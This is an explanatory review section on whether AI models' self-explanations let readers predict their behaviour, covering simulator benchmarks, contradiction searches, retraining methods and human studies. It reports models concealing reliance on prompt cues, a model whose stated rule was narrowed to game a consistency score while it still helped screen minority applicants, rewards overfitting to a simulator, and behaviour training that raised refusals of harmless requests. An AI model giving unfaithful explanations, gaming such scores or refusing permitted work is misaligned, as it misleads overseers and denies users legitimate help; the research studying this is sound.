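*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compares self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. It used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the model was supposed to recognise this. For the attributions, a program altered parts of the passage to find which most influenced the model's answer, then inserted those parts into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The simulator, GPT-5 mini, had to predict the exact wording of the model's answer to the second question. The table gives the increase in exact matches, in percentage points.

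| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting one sentence from the passage helped far more than the model's own post-hoc explanation. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Quoting single words barely helped, and adding them to a quoted sentence reduced the sentence's benefit.

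Chains of thought helped roughly five to seven times as much as post-hoc explanations. That differs from the 2023 results and from Hong and Roth's own study of StrategyQA, in which the two helped about equally. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, chains of thought helped less than the explanations in the models' replies.

The passages probably account for much of the difference, because a chain of thought about one question can contain the answer to another question about the same text. In one example, a model's reasoning includes the fact that the passage describes an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Given the reasoning, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, whereas it had predicted a date without the reasoning. However, the simulator could have taken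 the same information straight from the passage.

A test that used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers supports this interpretation. Llama's chains of thought raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with Llama in particular. The ranking may not hold for larger models, because the three explained models are much smaller than most of those in the January tests and belong to an earlier generation.

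### Summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit and colleagues tested longer outputs by having GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and answer health questions that the public had sent to a Taiwanese website. Student annotators checked how much of the information that an explanation led them to expect appeared in the model's next output. This share, called precision, was 0.81 for summaries with chains of thought and 0.89 with post-hoc explanations, but 0.51 and 0.59 for medical advice. The medical explanations also applied to a narrower range of cases, with a generality of 0.20 to 0.26 compared with about 0.5 for summaries.

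A larger test used GPT-4 Turbo instead of the annotators and covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Precision for summaries ranged from 0.66 for Llama's post-hoc explanations to 0.93 for Claude's chains of thought. For medical advice, every score was between 0.46 and 0.66. Chains of thought did better than post-hoc explanations for summaries in this test, but the students' result was the reverse, so neither kind is clearly better.

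The researchers suggest that models can describe a skill, such as summarising, more reliably than how they use medical knowledge. A small addition to a medical question can also change the advice completely. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if the question mentions a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it instead.

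The high scores for summaries are less impressive than they look. The models wrote those explanations under instructions to keep them general or face a heavy penalty for specific details. An explanation such as "include the key event" fits almost any competent summary, and a reader would expect as much without being told. As in the 2023 study, nobody made predictions without the explanation for comparison. Some of the low precision in the medical scores may come from the step that splits explanations into separate points, which GPT-4 Turbo did correctly for only 57% of medical explanations, compared with 96% for summaries.

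### Newer simulators and unexpected behaviour

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues scored self-explanations from GPT-5.2, the Claude 4.5 family and the Gemini 3 family, the newest proprietary models tested this way in these studies. Researchers have used later models mainly as simulators.

Poché and colleagues used four simulators, including Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, to predict the outputs of small text classifiers. Several kinds of explanation produced only small gains when the simulators were given the real class names, possibly because the simulators hardly used the explanations. Two methods had the same average score, 0.712, on a set of professions that included dentists, even though one listed dentistry and teeth as evidence for the class "dentist" and the other listed professors and faculty as evidence against it. Gains were clearest when the classes were hard to tell apart, such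 as anger and annoyance. A small gain can therefore mean that the simulator made little use of an informative explanation because the task looked easy without it.

*Would this change your answer?* describes a test in which simulators used the extra information but were no more accurate overall. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that returns a random number. It misread the code in 26 of 30 attempts when the two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

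Simulators then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 did this from the conversation alone, and again with one of three tools that describe what is happening inside the explained model. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B, and the results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as simulators. Some tool outputs corrected a prediction, but others misled the simulator, and the two effects cancelled out.

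The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the ordinary-language descriptions written by one tool stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. A simulator might learn that Gemma had registered the names "max" and "min", but would still have to guess whether renaming them would correct the mistake.

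## Retraining models that fail the requirement

A model fails a prediction test when its explanation doesn't match its later answers. Retraining can fix this by changing how the model describes its behaviour, or by changing the behaviour to fit the description. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) call these explanation training and behaviour training. Both change the model, whereas Bayesian Teaching only chooses a better explanation for an unchanged model.

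Training the model's explanations or its behaviour would raise simulation precision equally, but training the explanations is better in the penguin example. It would stop the model from claiming that all birds can fly, whereas training the behaviour would make the model say that penguins can fly. Readers would then predict the model's answer correctly, but the answer would be false.

In other cases, the behaviour should change. GPT-5.2's explanation was that it followed a principle of not intervening, but it chose to kill the men whichever group the car was heading for. Developers could train the model to explain that it spares women, but most would probably prefer to train it to follow the principle. The right fix depends on whether the explanation or the behaviour was acceptable, which a simulatability score doesn't show.

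### Searching for contradictory explanations

Some of the earliest work on the problem compared explanations with one another. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) calls two explanations inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the cases they explain. For example, a model might answer that there is an animal in a photograph because there is a dog in it, but also that the same photograph doesn't show a husky because there is no dog in it.

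One of these explanations misdescribes how the model reached its answer, or the model reasoned badly in one of the two cases. The contradiction alone doesn't show which. The model may have detected the dog when answering the first question and missed it when answering the second, in which case both explanations would be faithful.

Camburu and colleagues searched for contradictions in a model that judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The search has four steps:

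1. Train another network to work backwards, from the first sentence and an explanation to a second sentence that would lead the model to give that explanation.
2. Take an explanation the model has given and write statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its terms into a phrase typical of a different verdict.
3. Use the backwards network to turn each contradictory statement into a new second sentence.
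4. Give the new sentence to the model and check whether it produces one of the contradictory statements.

In one case, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model's explanation was that snowboarding is done outside. When it was "The guy is outside", the explanation was that snowboarding is not done outside.

Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new sentences realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine pairs, or one for every 22 test items. They also tried three times to find contradictions by reading the model's explanations, and found none. Reading a few dozen explanations without finding a problem is therefore very weak evidence that a model doesn't contradict itself.

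*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) made the second step more selective. Its program adds or removes "not", replaces an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one. It takes the opposites and unrelated nouns from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For one model, the old search took ten days to try 24 million statements and found a contradiction for 2.2% of the test items. The new search tried 88,000 statements in 40 minutes and found a contradiction for 12.9%.

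Explanations that people rate higher aren't always more consistent. On a set of commonsense questions, people gave one model's explanations an average score of 0.55 and another's 0.43, but the search found contradictions about twice as often for the first model (0.95% of questions compared with 0.42%).

To repair a model, a program looks up the things named in the input, picks one ConceptNet fact about each, and adds these facts to the input as sentences. One tested model had explained that a dirt bike is a motorbike, but gave the opposite explanation after a small change of wording. Once the input included the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, the model gave the correct explanation both times and also corrected its second verdict.

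On average, the added facts prevented 58% of the contradictions the search had found, but about a fifth of those that remained were new. The net effect varied widely. The share of test items with a contradiction fell from 12.9% to 11.5% for one model and from 3.1% to 2.4% for another. Because this repair pulls explanations and answers towards the same outside facts, it is less likely than most to produce explanations and answers that agree but are false.

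Freedom from contradiction is a weaker requirement than simulatability. The search detects only near-literal opposites. If a model stated that all birds can fly and later explained that penguins are too heavy to fly, the search would miss the contradiction.

### Training on consistent follow-up answers

Explanation-consistency finetuning, the method that Chen, Singh and colleagues illustrate with the sparrow, trains a model to keep its later answers consistent with its explanations. Finetuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Given a question and an explanation, GPT-4 writes follow-up questions that the explanation should help someone answer. The researchers then give Anthropic's Claude 2 the original question and explanation and instruct it to answer the follow-up questions consistently with them. Finally, they finetune a third model, Meta's LLaMA 2 with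 13 billion parameters, on the follow-up questions with their answers and explanations. They use different models to write and answer the follow-up questions because language models tend to favour their own outputs.

The researchers trained models on four datasets, three of them medical, and tested them on those and seven others. They use "consistency" to mean simulation precision, with a language model as the simulator.

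| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, training datasets | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Consistency, unseen datasets | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Consistency on rephrased questions, unseen datasets | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy, training datasets | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, unseen datasets | 66.5% | 68.8% |

The averages include losses on three of the seven unseen datasets, where accuracy fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, though none of these falls is large compared with its margin of error.

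The method does not determine whether training will change an explanation or the answers that conflict with it, and Chen and colleagues give an example of each. Before training, the model had explained an answer about the television series *The Flash* by claiming that shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. Its later answers never fitted this claim, and training made the explanation more precise. In the other example, the model had correctly given the release dates of two superhero films, but its consistency on related questions was only 0.06. Since the dates were right, the answers to the related questions were what needed to change. After training, the model gave the same dates and its related answers agreed with them, which raised consistency to 0.95.

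The method could still teach falsehoods, such as that penguins can fly, but accuracy did not fall on average, perhaps because GPT-4 and Claude 2 had much more factual knowledge than the model they were helping to train. When LLaMA 2 generated its own training data for StrategyQA, its consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms and its accuracy fell by 5.4%. On the same dataset, the main version of the method had raised consistency by about 10% and accuracy slightly. This result comes from one dataset and one small model, but the accuracy loss would be expected if a weaker model were adjusting its answers to fit its own mistaken explanations.

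Training a model to be more accurate is not a substitute for training it to give consistent or faithful explanations. Chen and colleagues found no correlation across datasets between gains in consistency and gains in accuracy. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two kinds of training more directly. Finetuning a 13-billion-parameter model on explanations built to fit its own predictions raised its faithfulness scores by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 for three styles of explanation. Finetuning on the correct answers alone often changed the scores by less than 0.01, or lowered them.

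### Prediction as a reward

In Counterfactual Simulation Training, Hase and Potts reward a model's chain of thought directly for helping a simulator predict the model. They used it in two settings. In one, the original question contains a cue, such as "I think the answer is no" or a comment that marks one option as correct, and the counterfactual input is the same question without the cue. In the other, a language model writes a related question of a more general kind. Each round of training has five steps:

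1. Produce a counterfactual input for every training question.
2. Have the model reason through and answer both inputs.
3. Ask a simulator to predict the model's answer to the counterfactual input, once with the model's reasoning about the original question and once with only its answer to that question.
4. If the simulator is wrong despite having the reasoning, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
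5. Train the model to produce reasoning that led to a correct prediction and to avoid reasoning that did not.

For a single prediction, the third step gives a simulatability gain of 1 if the reasoning corrected the simulator, −1 if it misled the simulator, and 0 if it made no difference.

In the rewriting step, the copy receives the model's answers to both questions. If a cue changed the answer, the rewritten reasoning must first give the reasons for the model's answer without the cue, then state that the cue changed the answer. If the cue made no difference, the reasoning must state that instead. Rewriting never changes the final answer. In a typical first round, about 80% of the original chains of thought already pass and rewriting succeeds for 90% of the rest, so 98% of the questions have a good example to train on.

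The final step minimises a loss, a number that is lower when the model does more of what the developer wants. Leaving out a small constant that only prevents numerical errors, the loss for one question is

loss = −*R* × log p(good) − 0.4 × *R* × log(1 − p(bad))

Here p(good) is the probability that the model would produce the reasoning and answer that passed, and p(bad) is the probability for the reasoning and answer that failed. The first term falls as p(good) rises towards 1, and the second grows quickly as p(bad) approaches 1. The weight *R* is 5 when the reasoning corrected or misled the simulator, so these cases count more than those where the reasoning made no difference. Hase and Potts also include many of the counterfactual inputs with the model's existing answers, which makes training less likely to change those answers.

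Their example is a physics question about how much harder the Sun would pull on Mars if it had twice the mass. A comment in the prompt marks the wrong option, four times as much, as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b stated that this option was right. After training, it worked out that the pull would only double, wrote that the comment "seems wrong physically", and chose the marked option anyway. A simulator can now predict that the model would answer correctly without the comment. But the model's answer to the original question is still wrong, because the method rewards a model for revealing that it relies on a cue, whether or not it should.

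On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of uninfluenced cases. Across four datasets, the G-mean, which combines success at detecting influenced answers and at avoiding false alarms, rose by 31 to 48 points. The improvement also carried over to new subjects. After a smaller model was trained on general-knowledge questions with cues, its G-mean on medical board exam questions rose from 0.25 to 0.72.

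Asking for better explanations achieved much less than training. A prompt describing exactly how the simulation test worked raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer had almost no effect.

Hase and Potts compared rewriting with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight chains of thought for each question and learns from the ones that pass.

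| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | about 2 hours | more than 10 hours |
| G-mean on kinds of cue not used in training | 81% | about 67% |
| Average length of reasoning (137 words before) | 133 words | 187 words |

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce explanations that the model produces, and a model that seldom mentions cues produces few good ones. It also seems to have rewarded longer explanations, perhaps because they are more likely to include the useful detail. Rewriting adds the missing sentence about the cue directly. This advantage is smaller for general counterfactual inputs, where rewriting succeeds only 70% to 80% of the time even with ten attempts. For these inputs, Hase and Potts combined rewriting with 16 sampled chains of thought per question.

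### Telling better explanations from easier answers

If a simulator predicts a model's answers more accurately after retraining, the explanations may have improved, or the answers may have become easier to guess. Measuring the simulator's accuracy without the explanations distinguishes these two cases. In this invented example, the simulator predicts both retrained models equally accurately when it sees the explanations.

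| | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 74% | 2 points |
| Retrained model A | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| Retrained model B | 76% | 78% | 2 points |

Model A's explanations have improved, whereas Model B has only become more predictable, and its explanations add no more than before. Normalising the gain doesn't solve the problem, since B's normalised gain still rises slightly, from 2/28 to 2/24, only because fewer errors are left to correct.

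In the tests with cues, the simulator's success without the reasoning barely changed during training, so nearly all of the improvement came from the reasoning. Results on the general counterfactual inputs were less encouraging. Training increased what the reasoning added to the simulator's accuracy from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the sentence task, and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On everyday-morality and law questions, the simulator became more accurate mainly because the answers became easier to predict without the reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell slightly with or without the reasoning.

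These gains are small even though Hase and Potts chose questions that left much room for improvement. They kept only general counterfactual inputs for which the simulator's own answer differed from the model's, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. Few general-knowledge questions met this condition, which may partly explain the lack of progress on them.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure predictions without explanations, so the rise from 66.7% to 73.3% could come partly from better explanations and partly from greater predictability. Greater predictability can be an improvement, as it was in the superhero film example, but a developer who reports it as better explanation has misidentified what changed.

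Retraining aimed at a model's explanations can also change its behaviour. Without the reasoning, the simulator usually predicts that a cue had no effect, so the reasoning can correct that prediction only when the cue did change the answer. A high value of *R* therefore gives extra weight to examples in which a cue changed the model's answer, and may train the model to follow cues more often. Hase and Potts chose an *R* of 5 because, for large enough models, it kept how often cues changed answers about the same.

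A chain of thought complicates the distinction further because it comes before the answer and can affect it. Before training, the model in the Mars example may have chosen the marked option without doing any physics. After training, it may solve the problem first and then defer to the comment. In that case, training made the explanation accurate by changing the process it describes.

### Where the training stops working

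Hase and Potts found that training helped little with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. It raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model learned to explain the training examples perfectly but still failed on new questions. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

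Another experiment moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one. The model then had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen, and it could only guess which of the six kinds to discuss. If it described its response to a comment in the prompt but the new question quoted a professor, the explanation didn't help the simulator. The same difficulty may limit training on general counterfactual inputs, because they can differ from the original question in so many ways that an explanation covering all of them would be very long.

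Skill at one kind of counterfactual input also didn't transfer to the other, so a developer would need training data for each kind of prediction users want to make. Retraining usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. In one run, accuracy on a separate set of science and engineering questions fell only from 90.2% to 90.1%. Hase and Potts expect that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent the loss, but they haven't tested this.

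### Teaching models to report their own rules

A model could also learn to state the rule behind a whole class of decisions, much as Ruth's lender could publish its points table. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this with rules they had instilled themselves. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats. The options differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character has a random weight from −100 to 100 for every attribute.

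The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the attribute weights behind those choices. They used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it now applied. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. They then finetuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and those they used.

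| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, which had never seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also learning from correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no instilled weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters with no instilled weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

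Because the weights were random, a model could not have used common sense to work out whether Macbeth likes high ceilings, and the original models' reports confirm this. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.74, so its reports now account for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 29%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

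The last two rows are the most relevant to ordinary use because they concern preferences that nobody instilled. They are also harder to interpret, because the models' ideas about what a character would like presumably come from common knowledge, which a model could also use to guess its weights.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning the choices may have given the models a tendency to report matching weights as a side effect. The researchers also didn't test whether a reader could use the reports to predict the models' choices, though a list of five weights is well suited to that. They tested only decisions that combine several attributes, and the training requires the developer to already know the correct weights.

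Pres and colleagues removed that last condition by scoring a model's reports against its own behaviour. They trained a model to imitate 100 named, biased coins. For half of the coins, the training data included only sequences of flips, not the probability of heads. They then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. On ten coins held out of this stage, the fit between the stated probabilities and the model's flips rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other coins did about as well, at 0.62.

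Models can also be trained to predict only whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* turns experiments on prompts into yes/no questions of this kind. For the misread code, the question was whether renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change the model's description. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. After training, the models did better on prompts from a new source and on questions with planted hints, which were not used in training.

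Training the same models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and more mixed results, possibly because of errors in the training material. The correct answer to a yes/no question comes from running the edited prompt 30 times, but an investigating language model wrote the example explanations, and the researchers think many of them were partly wrong. The weaker results are unfortunate because readers must already suspect the right cause for a yes/no question to be useful, and an open-ended explanation can mention a cause they hadn't thought of.

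### Both repairs on one model

Pres and colleagues also applied both repairs to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a setting where behaviour matters more than self-knowledge. They asked it to state in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those that could elicit hate speech. Separately, they gave it a request from that category. A jury of eight then judged whether the response followed the stated rule. The jurors were copies of the original model with instructions to take different moral views, and the consistency score φ is the average of their verdicts. The two kinds of training minimise

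explanation training: −φ × log p(rule)

behaviour training: −φ × log p(response)

averaged over many samples. The first makes rules more likely if they fit the model's responses, and the second makes responses more likely if they fit its rules.

Gemini 2.5 Flash tested the results by predicting whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the stated rule. Before training, the rules were slightly misleading, with an NSG of −0.09. Explanation training alone raised the NSG to 0.81. Behaviour training alone lowered it to −0.29 but cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. It also increased refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Doing both kinds of training at once gave an NSG of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5% for the harmful requests.

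The examples show how explanation training achieved its score. In one, a user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and point out candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model had a rule against discriminatory content but agreed to help. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still agreed, but its rule now prohibited only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, so helping no longer broke the rule.

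This outcome has some value, because an auditor who reads the narrow rule will no longer expect the model to refuse discriminatory requests and can see what needs fixing. But a developer who looked only at the NSG of 0.81 would miss that the model still helps with those requests.

Empty solutions were also a constant problem. Early versions tended to settle on "be safe" for everything, a rule that almost any response can be said to follow. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific criteria in the prompt and chose jurors with conflicting views, who should disagree about a vague rule. They also penalised refusals that the rule didn't require, because a model that refuses everything and says so is perfectly consistent. These measures worked less well for Qwen3-8B, which complied with so many requests that the training data contained few refusals for it to explain.

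### Overfitting to the simulator

A model trained on a simulator's verdicts learns to produce whatever improves them, even if it would not help another reader. In the university example, the jurors were told to reject any rule that addressed a different topic from the request, but all eight approved the rule about suicide instructions and explosives, so the training rewarded it.

Behaviour training shows the same weakness. The jurors, which were copies of Llama, rated the model's responses as increasingly consistent with its rules, but Gemini's predictions became worse when it was given those rules. A developer who had used Llama for both training and testing would have reported a success. Pres and colleagues suggest that the rules remained vague, and that language models differed in which requests they treated as excluded.

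The result for explanation training is more reassuring, because the improvement persisted after the change from Llama to Gemini. Hase and Potts kept six kinds of cue out of training, which guards against a model that merely memorises the cues. But their main experiments used a single simulator, Qwen3-235B, so those results don't show how much another reader would gain. They found that the choice of simulator affects training. Reinforcement learning without rewriting gave very weak results with most of the simulators they tried, and worked better when the simulator reasoned before predicting.

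A reward can also reinforce text that helps the simulator for the wrong reason. In Poché and colleagues' test, for example, a model could raise its reward just by decoding the class labels.

A developer can reduce the risk by testing with a simulator from a different model family and by including explanations that ought to fail, such as vague rules or rules taken from another topic. If the training simulator accepts these, the developer needs to fix the reward before retraining the model. Changing the simulator is only a partial safeguard, because language models learn from much of the same text and may interpret explanations in similar ways. An explanation that works for both Llama and Gemini could still mislead a person.

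## Checking a formal requirement against people

With a formal definition and a language model as the simulator, researchers can score far more explanations than people could read. Mayne and colleagues collected more than 145,000 explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI*, an unusually careful experiment with people, collected 2,166 predictions from students paid $15 an hour. Other researchers can repeat a formal calculation and get much the same score, and developers can use the score as a reward in training, as Hase and Potts did.

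A formal score can easily leave out what people want an explanation for, what they already know, and whether they would bother to read it. Experiments with people suggest that all three can change which explanation is best.

### Approval and prediction

The easiest way to involve people is to ask them whether an explanation seems good. Chen and colleagues, who introduced simulation precision in 2023, checked whether such ratings could replace a prediction test. For each question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation. The researchers calculated the precision of these four explanations and asked people to rate their plausibility. They then correlated the two measures across the four explanations for each question and averaged the correlations over all the questions.

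Plausible explanations were practically no better a guide to the model's other answers than implausible ones, with an average correlation of 0.012. Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so people agreed to some extent on which explanations were plausible, and the ratings weren't just noise.

Noise in the precision scores could be obscuring a weak relationship with plausibility. Each yes/no question had ten follow-up questions, and readers could predict an answer to little more than half of them, so a typical score rests on about six predictions. But noise is unlikely to be obscuring a strong relationship. Even if only a fifth of the variation in precision reflected real differences between explanations, a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of roughly 0.28.

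The result matters because developers already train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more common. If people judge explanations by their plausibility, this training would reward plausible but misleading explanations, like GPT-4's about bacon sandwiches in Casablanca.

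Chen and colleagues conclude only that training on approval may not improve precision, and they didn't train a model to test this. Their raters also judged one explanation at a time. Someone who saw "all birds can fly" next to the same model's answer about penguins could easily rate the explanation lower, so approval might work better as a training signal if raters saw several answers together.

### Which explanations help people predict

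In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had students predict the outputs of small neural networks. One task was to judge whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other was to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each of the 39 tests used one task and one of five kinds of explanation:

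- LIME lists the five features that matter most near the input, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar case that the network has stored, and the features that make it similar.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the output changes.
- Composite combines the other four.

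Students took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for those inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its correct label and the network's output, and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that always giving the correct label in the forward test, or always predicting an unchanged output in the counterfactual test, would score only 50%.

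The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns of results group the predictions by task, and the last two group the same predictions by kind of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
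| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |
| *Accuracy without explanations* | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Only two of the twenty changes, LIME for income and Prototype in the counterfactual test, are clearly above zero. Twenty comparisons would produce about one such result by chance, so both need to be replicated. Some of the gain could also have come from practice, because students answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group that did this without seeing explanations. The margins of error are also wide enough that the other methods may have produced useful gains that the test didn't detect.

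One failure shows that readers need an explanation that still applies when the input changes. The network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" made this output very likely. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and also replaced two other words, so the explanation no longer applied and gave students no information about what the network would do. The output changed to negative, which only seven of 13 students predicted after seeing one of the five kinds of explanation.

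The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. They gave some of the highest ratings to Composite explanations, which didn't clearly improve their predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the chance of predicting correctly, and the range for income was similar. Higher ratings may therefore go with slightly better predictions, but they can't replace testing people's predictions. This agrees with the result of Chen and colleagues, and here the same people gave the ratings and made the predictions.

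Some students said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they couldn't look at while predicting in the forward test. A language model with the examples in its prompt doesn't have this problem, so an explanation may score higher with the model because of details that a person would forget.

What readers already know can even determine whether an explanation helps or harms them. *Would this change your answer?* tested retrained models' explanations on five language models acting as simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weaker simulators and misled the stronger ones, presumably because the stronger ones were already more accurate and so lost more accuracy when they believed the retrained models' confident mistakes. A developer would need to know which of these simulators the users most resemble. GPT-4 agreed well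 with human annotators on StrategyQA, but that doesn't establish which simulator best matches users on another task.

### When people have their own decision to make

Predicting a model's output is rarely anyone's job. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a prediction task with a decision that people might want help with. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered 75% of these questions correctly.

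The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates it had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could reveal a mistake. In one case, the list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beetroot. In another, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and guessed what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

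| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Correct guesses when the explanation contained a mistake | 40% | 41% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

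People scored equally well on the guessing task with either explanation. When people made their own decisions, similar plates helped them notice the AI's mistakes much more, yet most people preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. Preferences in the guessing task happened to favour similar plates, but a developer couldn't have known that these were more useful without the second experiment. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

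They suggest that the results differed because of how much effort people made. Participants in the first experiment found the lists more demanding, but they couldn't guess the AI's decision without studying them. In the second, participants could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A further study with only 11 participants supports this idea. Participants made their own decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, and eight of them preferred similar plates, as most people had in the guessing task.

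Overall, the explanations helped somewhat. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with only a recommendation, and 74% with both a recommendation and an explanation. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

These results don't directly test counterfactual simulatability, because participants guessed the AI's decision about the same plate that the explanation described. Guessing its decision about a new plate would have required them to learn more about how the AI worked. But a counterfactual test also makes people read the explanation, so a good score shows what readers can do with it if they pay attention, but not whether they would pay attention without the test.

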